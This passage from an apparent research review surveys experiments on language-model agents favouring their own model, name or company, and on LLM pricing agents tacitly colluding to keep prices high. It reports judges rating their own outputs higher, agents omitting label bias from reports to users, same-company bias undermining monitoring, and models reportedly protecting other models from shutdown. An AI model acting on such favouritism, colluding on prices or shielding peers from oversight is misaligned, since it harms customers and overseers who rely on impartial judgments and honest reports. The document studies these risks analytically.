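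Hiding authorship made agents less likely to abandon correct answers. On the medical questions, correct Qwen 2.5 32B agents switched to a wrong peer's answer 64% less often, while wrong agents switched to a correct peer's answer only 15% less often. Across the tests, however, the accuracy of the groups' final answers stayed largely unchanged.

The prompts didn't say that the other debater was a copy, so this is deference to another agent, not favouritism towards copies. The deference was weaker but still present when the copies played different roles, such as doctor and mathematician. An experiment on copies therefore needs to distinguish an agent's reaction to its own kind from its general tendency to defer. Del Giudice and colleagues come closer to this than Choi and colleagues, because they always showed agents who had sent a message and changed only the group labels.

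### When the other group is human

If any visible boundary can divide agents, the boundary between AI systems and people might also divide them. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 GPT-4o mini agents divide points between two other participants. Each agent chose one of 13 options, ordered from the most favourable to one recipient to the most favourable to the other.

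Agents split into two arbitrary groups favoured their own group. In one version of the task, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, and option 4 gave 15 to the member of the agent's own group and 9 to the outsider. The average choice was 4.2, compared with about 6.9 when both recipients came from the same group. But when the researchers told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the average was 6.7 and the favouritism was no longer detectable.

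Wang and colleagues suggest that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which overrides their bias towards a group. Soffer and colleagues' results partly support this. Their models were not significantly less likely to follow a human majority than an unlabelled one, though this may be because the models assumed that unlabelled participants were human. But they followed a majority of AI assistants 5.6 points more often than a human one.

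When models answered without reasoning, a lone human with the right answer did not reduce conformity to such a majority. Conformity to the wrong answer was 17.4% when all seven participants were AI assistants and 20.0% when one of them was the human. When the models reasoned first, the human's answer slightly reduced conformity, from 8.1% to 6.9%.

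## Experiments on favouritism in judging, choosing and sharing

In most of the group experiments, agents had little information beyond a label. A buying agent usually has to assess something before it trades, such as a mill's written proposal, and a bias towards its own model could affect that assessment. The agent might favour the model's name, or it might favour text that the model could have written itself. Either bias can occur without the other, so they need separate tests.

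### A preference that follows the stated name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments with about 41,000 queries to eight models. Most of the experiments used a word-association task. The model received sixteen words, half of them pleasant ("love", "success") and half unpleasant ("hate", "failure"), and had to write one of two names, such as "GPT" or "Gemini", after each. A model would score 100% if it gave itself all the pleasant words and its rival all the unpleasant ones, and about 50% if it had no preference.

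On the companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all scored between 87% and 98%. But the preference disappeared when Lehr and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, which developers use to build agents. They suspected that the cause was the system prompt, which on the website opens by stating that the model is ChatGPT. Developers start without that line. Without it, GPT-4o did not identify itself consistently, and when the researchers asked which version of Claude it was, it readily answered Claude 2.0. So they added one sentence telling the model what it was, either truthfully or falsely.

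| What GPT-4o could read about its identity | GPT over Gemini | GPT over Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Website, with its usual system prompt | 98% | 90% |
| Programming interface, no identity stated | 53% | 51% |
| Programming interface, own name | 94% | 91% |
| Programming interface, rival's name | 0.2% | 0.4% |

When GPT-4o was given the name Gemini, it assigned Gemini nearly every pleasant word. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed less completely. Its preference for itself over Claude fell from 90% to 12% when it was given Claude's name, but its preference for itself over GPT fell only from 99% to 56%. Models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families also preferred themselves when given their true names, and a false name weakened or reversed the preference. The effect appeared even with "Kingo", a model the researchers made up. The sentence "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference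 for GPT, so reading the name alone isn't enough to cause the effect.

This is strong evidence that self-identification can cause a preference, because only the sentence about identity changed. The preference also extended to the companies, with GPT-4o favouring OpenAI over Google 98% of the time under its own name and 10% under Gemini's. Existing reputations still mattered, since even as ChatGPT, GPT-4o preferred Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to OpenAI's Sam Altman.

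The models may only have been playing the part that the prompt gave them. Lehr and colleagues reply that telling the models to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the effect, but a model playing a part could ignore that instruction as easily as a model with a lasting bias. Their better evidence comes from a version that stated no identity, in which models matched pleasant words with "me" and unpleasant ones with "not me". The models therefore linked "me" with "good" before anyone supplied a name, perhaps because people tend to write favourably about themselves. The distinction may not matter much for the bakery, because if its agent's system prompt includes a name, the agent could favour that name whether it is playing a part or has a lasting bias.

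### What the 65.6% figure measures

Word association has no consequences for anyone, so Lehr and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for advice on three invented business decisions. In one, an executive was considering a job candidate who admired one model and thought another overrated. In the others, a software firm was considering a security tool and a hospital was considering a medical chatbot. Each product was built on one model and advertised as better than a rival built on another. Each of the 11,520 queries described a single candidate or product, and the model rated it on seven-point scales. Half of the queries gave the model its true name, and half gave it the rival's name.

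Lehr and colleagues report that the models favoured the option aligned with their stated identity 65.6% of the time. This figure is a *probability of superiority* calculated from ratings, and no model ever chose between two options. For the job candidate, it is the chance that a random rating of the candidate who praised the model's stated identity is higher than a random rating of the candidate who praised the rival, with ties counting as half.

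This chance depends on how consistent the ratings are as well as how far apart they are. If a model always gave one candidate 5.1 and the other 5.0, the chance would be 100%. In one hiring test, GPT-4o under its own name gave the candidate who praised GPT 5.17 on average, and the one who praised Gemini 4.98. The chance was 72%, although the averages differed by only 0.19 points.

The 65.6% therefore doesn't predict a share of hires or contracts. A buying agent that always took the higher-rated of two equal offers might choose its own model every time. If the other offer were a few cents cheaper, a rating advantage of a fifth of a point might not change any orders.

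The 65.6% average also combines two rather different results. The models' figures average about 60% under their true names and about 72% under a rival's name. Gemini averaged 50% under its own name, so it showed no overall preference for Gemini, but it clearly favoured GPT and Claude when given their names. It may have rated the rivals' products higher to begin with, so that its own name only made up the difference. Averaging the two conditions cancels out any constant liking for one brand and leaves the effect of identity. The 65.6% is therefore a fair measure of that effect, but an agent with its correct name may show less favouritism than this average.

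### A preference for one's own text

Developers often use language models to grade the output of other models, and researchers noticed early on that these judges favoured their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and favoured them, and that models that were better at recognising their own summaries favoured them more strongly. As Lehr and colleagues point out, this is only a correlation. A model may rate a certain style highly and also write in it.

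Later studies have tried to separate recognition from two other causes of self-preference, familiarity and quality. A judge may prefer text that it can easily predict, and a strong model that ranks its own answer first may be right.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

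bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

First place is rank 1, so a positive number means a model placed its own answer higher than the other models did. All eight models had a positive average, ranging from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The overall figure was 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.97, but it could hardly have scored higher, because it put its own answer first almost every time and the other judges put that answer about second.

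The judges saw no names, so name recognition can't explain the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 of the questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A likelier cause is that the models have different standards for a good answer. A model whose standards favour medical answers that list every exception will write such answers, and will rank them highly whoever wrote them. The method can't separate this effect from favouritism, and without completed reviews by doctors it can't show which judges were right.

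Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, 30 times over. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by guessing. In blind ratings, seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher scores on average. Much of this was deserved, since models that rated their own selections highly often had selections that other judges rated highly too.

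The models' preference for their own kind of selection was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that barely varied their scores. Including those two judges raised it to 0.18 points, though an analysis that let the bias differ between judges found no significant effect. This counts against familiarity as a general cause of favouritism, because each model should have found its own kind of selection the most familiar. But a list of story elements may be a much weaker cue than a page of text.

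Chae and colleagues then took selections that a judge had scored about equally and described each as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Selections described as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, regardless of who had made them, and all ten judges showed this preference. In a second test, research proposals described as the judge's own scored 0.20 points out of ten higher for overall quality but 0.12 lower for feasibility. So a label can bias a judge that shows no bias without one. Ansari and colleagues may have seen no such increase because they used model names, which have this effect only if the judge can identify its own.

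Other recent work suggests that earlier studies overstated how much judges prefer their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. Judges make mistakes on hard questions whichever model wrote the answer, so only the extra preference for their own wrong answers counts as self-preference. According to Chae and colleagues, uncertainty on hard questions accounted for almost 90% of the apparent effect.

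Self-recognition may still play some part. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges which outputs were their own and found that self-preference differed clearly between outputs the judges recognised and those they didn't. But a judge might identify an output as its own because it looks good. Similarly, Bai and colleagues found that models attributed good writing to the model families they ranked highest. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work in which judges favoured models that behave like them, so the preference may also extend beyond copies.

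### Security plans under the wrong names

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) found no overall self-preference when names were swapped on plans for defending computer networks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had each chosen security measures for seven attack scenarios at several budgets. The researchers rotated the names, so that ChatGPT's plan appeared as Claude's, Claude's as Gemini's, and so on. They compared the score each model gave the plan carrying its name with the score it had given the same plan when it was unlabelled.

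On a six-point scale, the name changed the average score by +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok. The overall average change was zero. The paper's introduction mentions moderate self-preference, but these figures don't support that as a general finding. Real effects in opposite directions could cancel out in the average, and there were only 27 comparisons per judge. It is also unclear whether each judge knew its own name, and Lehr and colleagues would predict no effect if it didn't.

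Labels that made a claim about quality did affect these judges. Calling a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender" raised its average score from 1.76 to 3.44. A seller might therefore improve its rating more by praising its product than by pretending to be a copy of the buyer.

### Favouring one's own company

An agent might also favour other products of the company that made it. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely the AI boom was to end in a crash within five years, and told them the user was considering investing in a particular AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. The GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

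In another test, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make their work more meaningful in 50% of its answers when the new job was at Anthropic, but in only 15% when the current job was. A user couldn't have noticed this difference from a single reading list.

In one test, AI agents chose the best of four answers to a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but a spreadsheet attributed them at random to two older Claude models and two older GPT models. An unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7, picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's agent Codex, running on GPT-5.4, picked those two labels equally often. On everyday questions,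 both agents tended to favour the answer labelled with their own company's model.

Both agents also preferred the labels of more capable models to those of weaker ones, and this effect was larger. Telling the agents to load only the columns needed for a fair assessment removed the label bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Specifying exactly which columns to load removed it in both. Neither agent mentioned the labels in its reports to the user.

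Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, so they caution against using the results to rank the companies. The labels also named other models from the agents' families rather than copies of the agents. Still, a small bias like this would be a problem if developers used one model to monitor another from the same company. Models have also reportedly acted to protect other models from shutdown.

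### Sharing when it costs something

An agent gives up nothing when it rates something or divides points between two other agents. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen tested how much this lack of personal stake matters, using fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 small societies. A typical society had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. All the agents in a society ran on the same model, so the members of both groups were copies of each other.

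For ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other group. It could then see a record of what it had given and received. Afterwards, Chen tested each agent with single decisions, with or without the record and with or without group labels. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the agent's own group minus the points given to the other.

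When the agents could keep nothing for themselves, a label without a record produced a median favouritism of about 6 points in the twelve models that responded strongly to it. When they could keep some of the points, the median fell to about 2, and GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism fell from 9.6 to 2.3. The record mattered more when agents could keep points. It added 7.8 points to Terra's favouritism, compared with 0.4 when they could keep nothing.

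The fall in favouritism from 6 to 2 exaggerates how much fairer the agents became, because agents without a record gave away fewer points and so had less to divide unequally. Most of them kept between 3.4 and 8.7 points, while most agents with a record kept fewer than 3. An agent that gives two points to its own group and none to the other has a favouritism of 2. If it gives all ten to its own group, its favouritism rises to 10, although it was completely one-sided both times.

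The next experiment avoids most of this difficulty because it reversed the direction of favouritism. Chen replaced the real record with invented ones and let agents divide points, even though doing so left them worse off. In the last column of the table, the groups favoured their own members, but the particular candidate from the agent's own group had been stingy to the agent, while the outsider had been generous to it.

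| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +6.0 | +1.2 | −5.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.0 | +0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

All of the OpenAI models favoured the other group if their own group had done so. Copying observed behaviour explains this better than loyalty to a label does. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards its own group. In the last test, the eleven stronger OpenAI models rewarded the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured their own group. An individual's good record can therefore outweigh its group label if the agent's model is capable enough to keep track of individuals.

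The effect of the record also depended on the prompt's wording in the smaller models. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect in GPT-4.1 mini. The effect stayed above 2 points under all four wordings in nine of the fifteen OpenAI models.

### Staying with a partner or leaving

Chen also let agents choose whom to deal with. In societies with a rich, a middle and a poor group, each agent was offered a free move to another group and could keep its wealth. Agents on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models never accepted, and on six others at most 10% did. Agents that stayed in the poor group usually explained that its members had supported them.

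Invitations had more effect on some models. When the richest other group invited them, 93% of agents on GPT-4o moved, but at most 3% did on each of six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Terra. After moving, agents on fourteen of the fifteen models favoured strangers with their new group's label over strangers with the old one.

After two members of an agent's own group had targeted it for five rounds while the rest went along, between 92% and 100% of agents on fourteen models gave up 3 of their 10 points to leave. In a market, such agents might stay with a familiar supplier for as long as it treated them well, whatever model it used. This loyalty could still harm new suppliers. On most of the stronger models, an established member received about 9 points and a newcomer about 1, although nobody had a grievance against the newcomer.

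### Large effects in old models and small ones in new models

The large effects of a name appeared in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old models. *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also tested older models. It found that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B accepted wrong answers more often from agents whose invented biographies resembled their own. The newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost equally in Chen's main test. Labels had practically no effect on them even when they lost no points by giving. These results do not establish that newer models are free of favouritism.

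But Chen's results don't show a steady decline. When giving was free, the effect of a label rose from 3.8 points for GPT-4o to 7.6 for GPT-5.1, 9.2 for GPT-5.4 and 9.6 for GPT-5.6 Terra, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Other tests still found mostly modest biases in models from 2026, including the judges Chae and colleagues tested and the Claude models that favoured Anthropic. Ansari and colleagues measured a large preference in GPT-5.6 Sol, but it may reflect taste rather than identity.

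The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can be fair. An agent dividing ten points between two strangers can give each of them five. Scoring a proposal or picking a winner has no equally obvious fair answer, so a model that always splits points evenly might still favour its own name as a judge. Lehr and colleagues' hiring test would be more informative about Astra than another points-splitting test.

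Astra's even splits also depended on how the other agents behaved. Astra gave five points to each side in 590 of 592 replies. Every other agent in its society was a copy that did the same, so there was no favouritism to imitate. When Chen showed Astra an invented record of other agents favouring their own groups, it favoured its own by 5.0 points. A record of only its own partisan choices had almost no effect, at 0.2 points. An agent that is fair among its copies may therefore start to favour its own group in a market where agents on other models already favour theirs.

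## Simulated price competition between identical and mixed models

Agents can compete on price without judging each other's work or sharing anything. A mill's selling agent, for example, could set a price every week and see only what the other mill charged. If both mills keep their prices high, the bakery pays more. Field studies have linked older pricing software to higher margins, so researchers want to know whether language models have the same effect, and whether it matters if the sellers use the same model.

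There is some reason to expect sellers using the same model to keep prices high more easily than sellers using different models. Sellers that can't communicate must each arrive at a high price separately and predict how the others would respond to a price cut. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, points out that both are easier when rivals make decisions in the same way. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than 20 models on tasks that include choosing the same option as another player without communicating. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, cites it for the finding that models from the same family converge more often.

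The pricing experiments build on *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024). According to Lee, they had two GPT-4 agents compete for 300 rounds with an instruction to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price, although they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to coordinate. Innocuous changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose. The agents often wrote that they wanted to avoid a price war, and according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), prices rose when Fish and colleagues inserted such reasoning. Because both agents used the same model, the experiment can't show whether sharing a model affects prices.

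### The pricing game and the collusion index

In the game that Fish and colleagues used, all sellers set their prices at the same time each round. A seller that charges less sells more but doesn't take the whole market, because the products differ slightly. If every price is high, some customers buy nothing.

Lee's version has four sellers, and each unit costs 1 to make. If every seller sets its most profitable price given the others' prices, they all charge 1.33 and earn about 0.08 each per round. If they acted as a single company, they would all charge 2.05 and earn about 0.20 each. But a seller that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34, and the others' earnings fall to 0.08 each.

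The *collusion index* measures how much of the possible gain from acting as one company the sellers achieve:

collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 at the competitive profit (0.08) and 1 at the monopoly profit (0.20). If the sellers earn 0.14 on average, the index is (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.5. Because the index measures profit, a low value doesn't always mean low prices. If all four sellers charge 3.00, so many customers leave that each seller earns only about 0.03. The index is then about −0.4, although the price is far above the monopoly level.

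### Four models in eleven markets

Lee used a cheap model from each of four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, all with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. Each agent had to maximise its firm's long-run profit. It saw all firms' prices for the last 20 rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave itself a short plan and lesson for the next round.

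In four of the eleven markets, all sellers ran on the same model. Six had two sellers on one model and two on another, and the last had one seller on each of the four models. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the last 50. A run counted as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

| Model used by all four sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
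|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

Sharing a model isn't enough to produce collusion. The Claude sellers settled on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after repeated one-cent cuts, while the other half settled higher. The GPT sellers mostly drifted above the monopoly price, which hurt both them and their customers. These sellers planned only to stay close to rivals' prices, without calculating profit, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

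The next table compares each mixed market with the average of the identical markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Index, mixed | Index, identical | Price, mixed | Price, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 |
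| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 |

Over all runs, the index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in identical ones, but the difference wasn't significant. Lee concludes that mixing does not reduce collusion by itself. The index was higher than expected in markets that paired Gemini with another model, and lower in the rest. But the evidence for any single market is weak, because none of the seven differences is significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons. The difference for the market with all four models is significant only in a second test.

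In each of the seven mixed markets, the average price was lower than the average when the same models competed against their own copies. The market with Gemini and Claude had the highest index of all, but it wasn't unusually expensive. Its price was almost exactly the monopoly price, whereas 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs had frozen at 3.00 and lost customers. The largest price differences were in markets with GPT, whose copies charged so much that they reduced their own profits, and it would be misleading to call that successful collusion. The three mixed markets without GPT were cheaper by 0.02 to 0.15, which could be chance because runs of the same market varied so much. Mixing models did not reliably reduce the sellers' profits, but it may have helped their customers a little.

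### Who raised prices and who profited

Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, and Claude at 2.50. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average and GPT at 1.87, both with a lot of variation. In markets without GPT, prices usually fell at first and then settled. After round 30, Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing their prices, even when a rival undercut them. A market's final price therefore depended heavily on its sellers' opening prices and on when they stopped cutting.

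Gemini sellers could raise prices for everyone. A market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers had an average price of 1.82, compared with 1.51 in the all-DeepSeek market. The DeepSeek sellers benefited more. They charged 1.79 on average, against Gemini's 1.85, and reached an index of 0.87, against Gemini's 0.59. After round 30, Gemini sellers that were undercut by a rival lowered their own prices in the next round only 22% of the time.

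In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Lee describes the order as the same in the market with all four models, although Claude was slightly ahead of DeepSeek there. Economists call this pattern *price leadership*, in which one firm keeps the price up while the others charge a little less and take more of the sales. It complicates legal liability because the firm whose agent raises prices may gain the least.

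Some sellers also did better alongside another model than among their copies. DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.24 among themselves, but 0.26 alongside GPT, 0.39 alongside Claude and 0.87 alongside Gemini. Claude sellers earned more alongside Gemini than among themselves, but much less alongside DeepSeek or GPT. By contrast, agents in the theory section's simple population model always gained from meeting more of their own kind, because they recognised copies and cooperated only with them.

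GPT also had a large effect on whether prices settled, and its presence mattered more than the number of different models in a market. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs with a GPT seller, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without one. Among markets without GPT, prices settled about as often when sellers used two different models as when they all used the same one.

### Which differences weaken collusion

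In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that differences between sellers make collusion fragile. They mostly used two sellers, run on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the same kind of market. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. A *patient* agent's prompt told it to value profit in the next round at 95% of profit now, while an *impatient* agent valued only profit in the current round.

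| Two sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| Both impatient | about 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Both patient, one unable to see its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model | 21% |

The sellers in the first four rows were copies of the same model with different instructions or information. Only the last row pairs different models, with 32 billion and 14 billion parameters. Those sellers colluded about as much as two copies did but took much longer to settle, averaging 458 rounds instead of 195. The larger model kept its price steady while the smaller one experimented and then followed.

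These results fit Lee's better than the word "fragility" suggests. To collude, sellers need a reason to give up a quick profit, and an impatient seller has none. Sellers also need to notice when a rival cuts its price, which they can't do reliably without seeing the rival's prices. Changing a seller's goal or information can therefore prevent collusion even between copies, but replacing only its model may not.

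It is also unclear whether the mismatch in patience itself lowered prices. The mixed pair's price, 10% above the competitive level, is about halfway between the results for two impatient sellers and two patient ones, so one seller's impatience could explain it. When Keppo and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 mini, two impatient sellers charged 29% below the competitive price and two patient ones 57% above it, while a mixed pair charged 36% above it, well over halfway between the two. The comparisons of data access and model size lack a natural control, a market in which both sellers have the poorer data or the smaller model.

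Q-learning, an older type of algorithm that learns by trial and error, disrupted collusion more. The patient DeepSeek agent never reached a stable high price against it within 1,000 rounds. The agent tried to signal stability by holding its price, but the Q-learning seller kept jumping between prices. Two language models from different companies may behave more like each other than like such an algorithm.

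Markups also fell as the number of sellers rose. Prices were 36% above the competitive level with three patient copies, 11% above it with four, and 3% above it with five. Results for two sellers therefore may not apply to a market of Lee's size, whatever models the sellers use.

### Same-model and cross-company pairs

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared copies with models from other companies in a market where firms choose quantities instead of prices. Two firms decided how much to make of two products, and the price of each product fell as total output rose. Each firm had lower costs for one of the products. The firms could collude by dividing the market, each specialising in one product and leaving the other to its rival. An earlier study of this market, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), had paired only identical models so that differences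 between models wouldn't complicate the results.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored each run from 0 to 4 by how far the firms had divided the market beyond the competitive outcome. The average scores without any measures against collusion were as follows.

| Same model | Score | Different models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 |
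| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 |

Pairs of copies had an average collusion score of 2.98, compared with 3.22 for mixed pairs. With 15 runs for each pairing, chance could easily account for that gap, but there is no sign that copies colluded more. Half of all runs reached the maximum score, so differences among the most collusive pairs might not show up.

These studies differ less in their findings about models than in what they count as a difference between sellers. Both Lee and Bracale Syrnikov et al. changed the model but kept the sellers' goal and information the same, and neither found that copies reliably colluded more than mixed models. The large reductions in collusion that Keppo et al. found among language-model pairs came from changing the goal or information of sellers using the same model.

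The software around the model can also affect prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that chose a price every round and saw the full history, including rivals' prices, could keep prices high against agents of the same kind. Other agents received a summary of their own profits and only periodically chose a probability for each price. These agents moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. When the two kinds met, one could set a high price while the other repeatedly undercut it, and prices could still stay above cost.

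*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the collusive tendency of reasoning models largely overrides what a firm asks for in its prompt. That can't be true of every model and market. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to avoid collusion, two patient sellers lowered their prices almost to cost. But in the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written ban lowered the average score only from 3.10 to 3.02.

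### Behaving alike without recognising a copy

The sellers didn't know whether their rivals were copies, so these results don't show how they would act if they knew. Lee's prompt describes four firms, labelled A to D, that sell one product each, without mentioning what runs them. A Gemini agent competing with three copies of itself therefore starts with the same information as one in a mixed market, and it opens at 3.00 in both. Any later difference in its behaviour comes from the prices it sees.

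Identical prices are a poor clue to a rival's model, though the agents could in theory have guessed it. Sellers often match prices for other reasons, and models are bad at recognising their own output even when they have whole texts to read. Lee counted uses of ten strategic terms in the agents' plans and lessons, such as "undercut", "price war" and "cooperate". None of these terms concerned the rivals' identity, so searching the same texts for remarks about identical models could still be informative.

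The other main comparisons have the same limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tell an agent, "You compete against 1 other firm", and Keppo and colleagues call the rival the "opponent". No one seems to have published a pricing or auction experiment in which sellers are told which models their rivals run on. So these experiments measure the effect of sellers behaving alike, as in the earlier example of two mills that both quote 84 cents, and can't detect identity discrimination.

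Copies of a model can err in the same direction without recognising each other, though the measured effect is small. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, examined bids from twenty models by nineteen developers, with three different prompts for each model. They removed the part of each bid that the details of the order could explain and compared what was left. The correlation was 0.053 between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. A correlation of 0.053 means that the unexplained part of one copy's bids accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in the other's.

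Recognising that a rival uses the same model could still add to such effects. In the traveler's dilemma, several of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested named the top price when told that the other seller made decisions like theirs. That game lasted one round. In a long market, a seller can watch what its rivals do and may soon respond only to that, whatever model they use. However, Lee's results suggest that even a short-lived effect could matter. If a label made Claude sellers start with higher prices or cut them less in the first 30 rounds, the market might keep the resulting price for the rest of the game.

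### The missing experiment

A researcher could test this by adding one sentence to Lee's prompt. Some sellers would be told that all their rivals run on the same model as they do, and others that all their rivals run on different models. A third group would be told nothing about models. The researcher would use all three prompts both in markets where every seller runs on the same model and in markets where every seller runs on a different one, so that each statement is true in one kind of market and false in the other. The prompt would say "the same model as you" because agents may not know the name of their own model.

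If prices depended on which models were actually competing, and not on what sellers were told about their rivals, the cause would be that identical models behave alike. Hiding the models' identities would then be useless, but changing the mix of models might change prices. If sellers charged more whenever they were told that their rivals were copies of themselves, even when this was false, the cause would be their belief. Hiding identities could then lower prices. A dishonest seller could also pretend to be a copy, wait for the others to raise their prices and undercut them.

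Prices might instead rise only when the statement was true. That would suggest that believing it encourages a seller to try a high price, but that only real copies respond in a way that sustains that price. Or prices might fall because sellers expected their copies to undercut them, much as GPT-5.4 mini expected a perfectly similar player to defect. Telling sellers about their rivals' models would then help customers.

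Another prompt could state that the rivals tend to reach the same conclusions, without mentioning models. If it changed prices as much as the statement about copies did, sellers would probably be responding to expected similarity, as Cuhel and colleagues found in simpler games. The researcher could also force one seller to cut its price in a late round and vary whether the others are told that this seller is a copy. Since each seller charges all customers the same price, it can't offer a copy better terms, but it might retaliate less against one.

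Detecting a modest effect could take many runs. All-DeepSeek markets have room to become either more or less collusive, but their results vary so much that reliably detecting a change of 0.2 in the index would take several times Lee's 20 runs per market. Claude markets are more consistent, but their profits are already close to the monopoly level, so they have little room to become more collusive. A first test could use far fewer model calls by looking only at opening prices, which sellers set before they have anything to react to. Gemini and Claude opened at exactly the same price in all of Lee's runs, so if a sentence about copies changed their opening prices, a few calls to each model would probably show it.

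## Simulated supply chains and shared resources

In the pricing experiments, every agent was a seller and a formula stood in for the customers. In a supply chain, the customers can be agents too. The bakery's agent buys flour from the mills' agents, which buy grain from merchants' agents. Any of these agents could treat a trading partner differently because of the model that partner runs on. This could affect firms in four main ways, each involving several steps, and there is evidence for only some of the steps.

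| What might happen | Steps with some evidence | Steps that are still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A buyer favours bids from its own model | Models favour their own name or family in ratings, and other models from their own company when delegating work | The preference outweighs a price difference and shifts orders |
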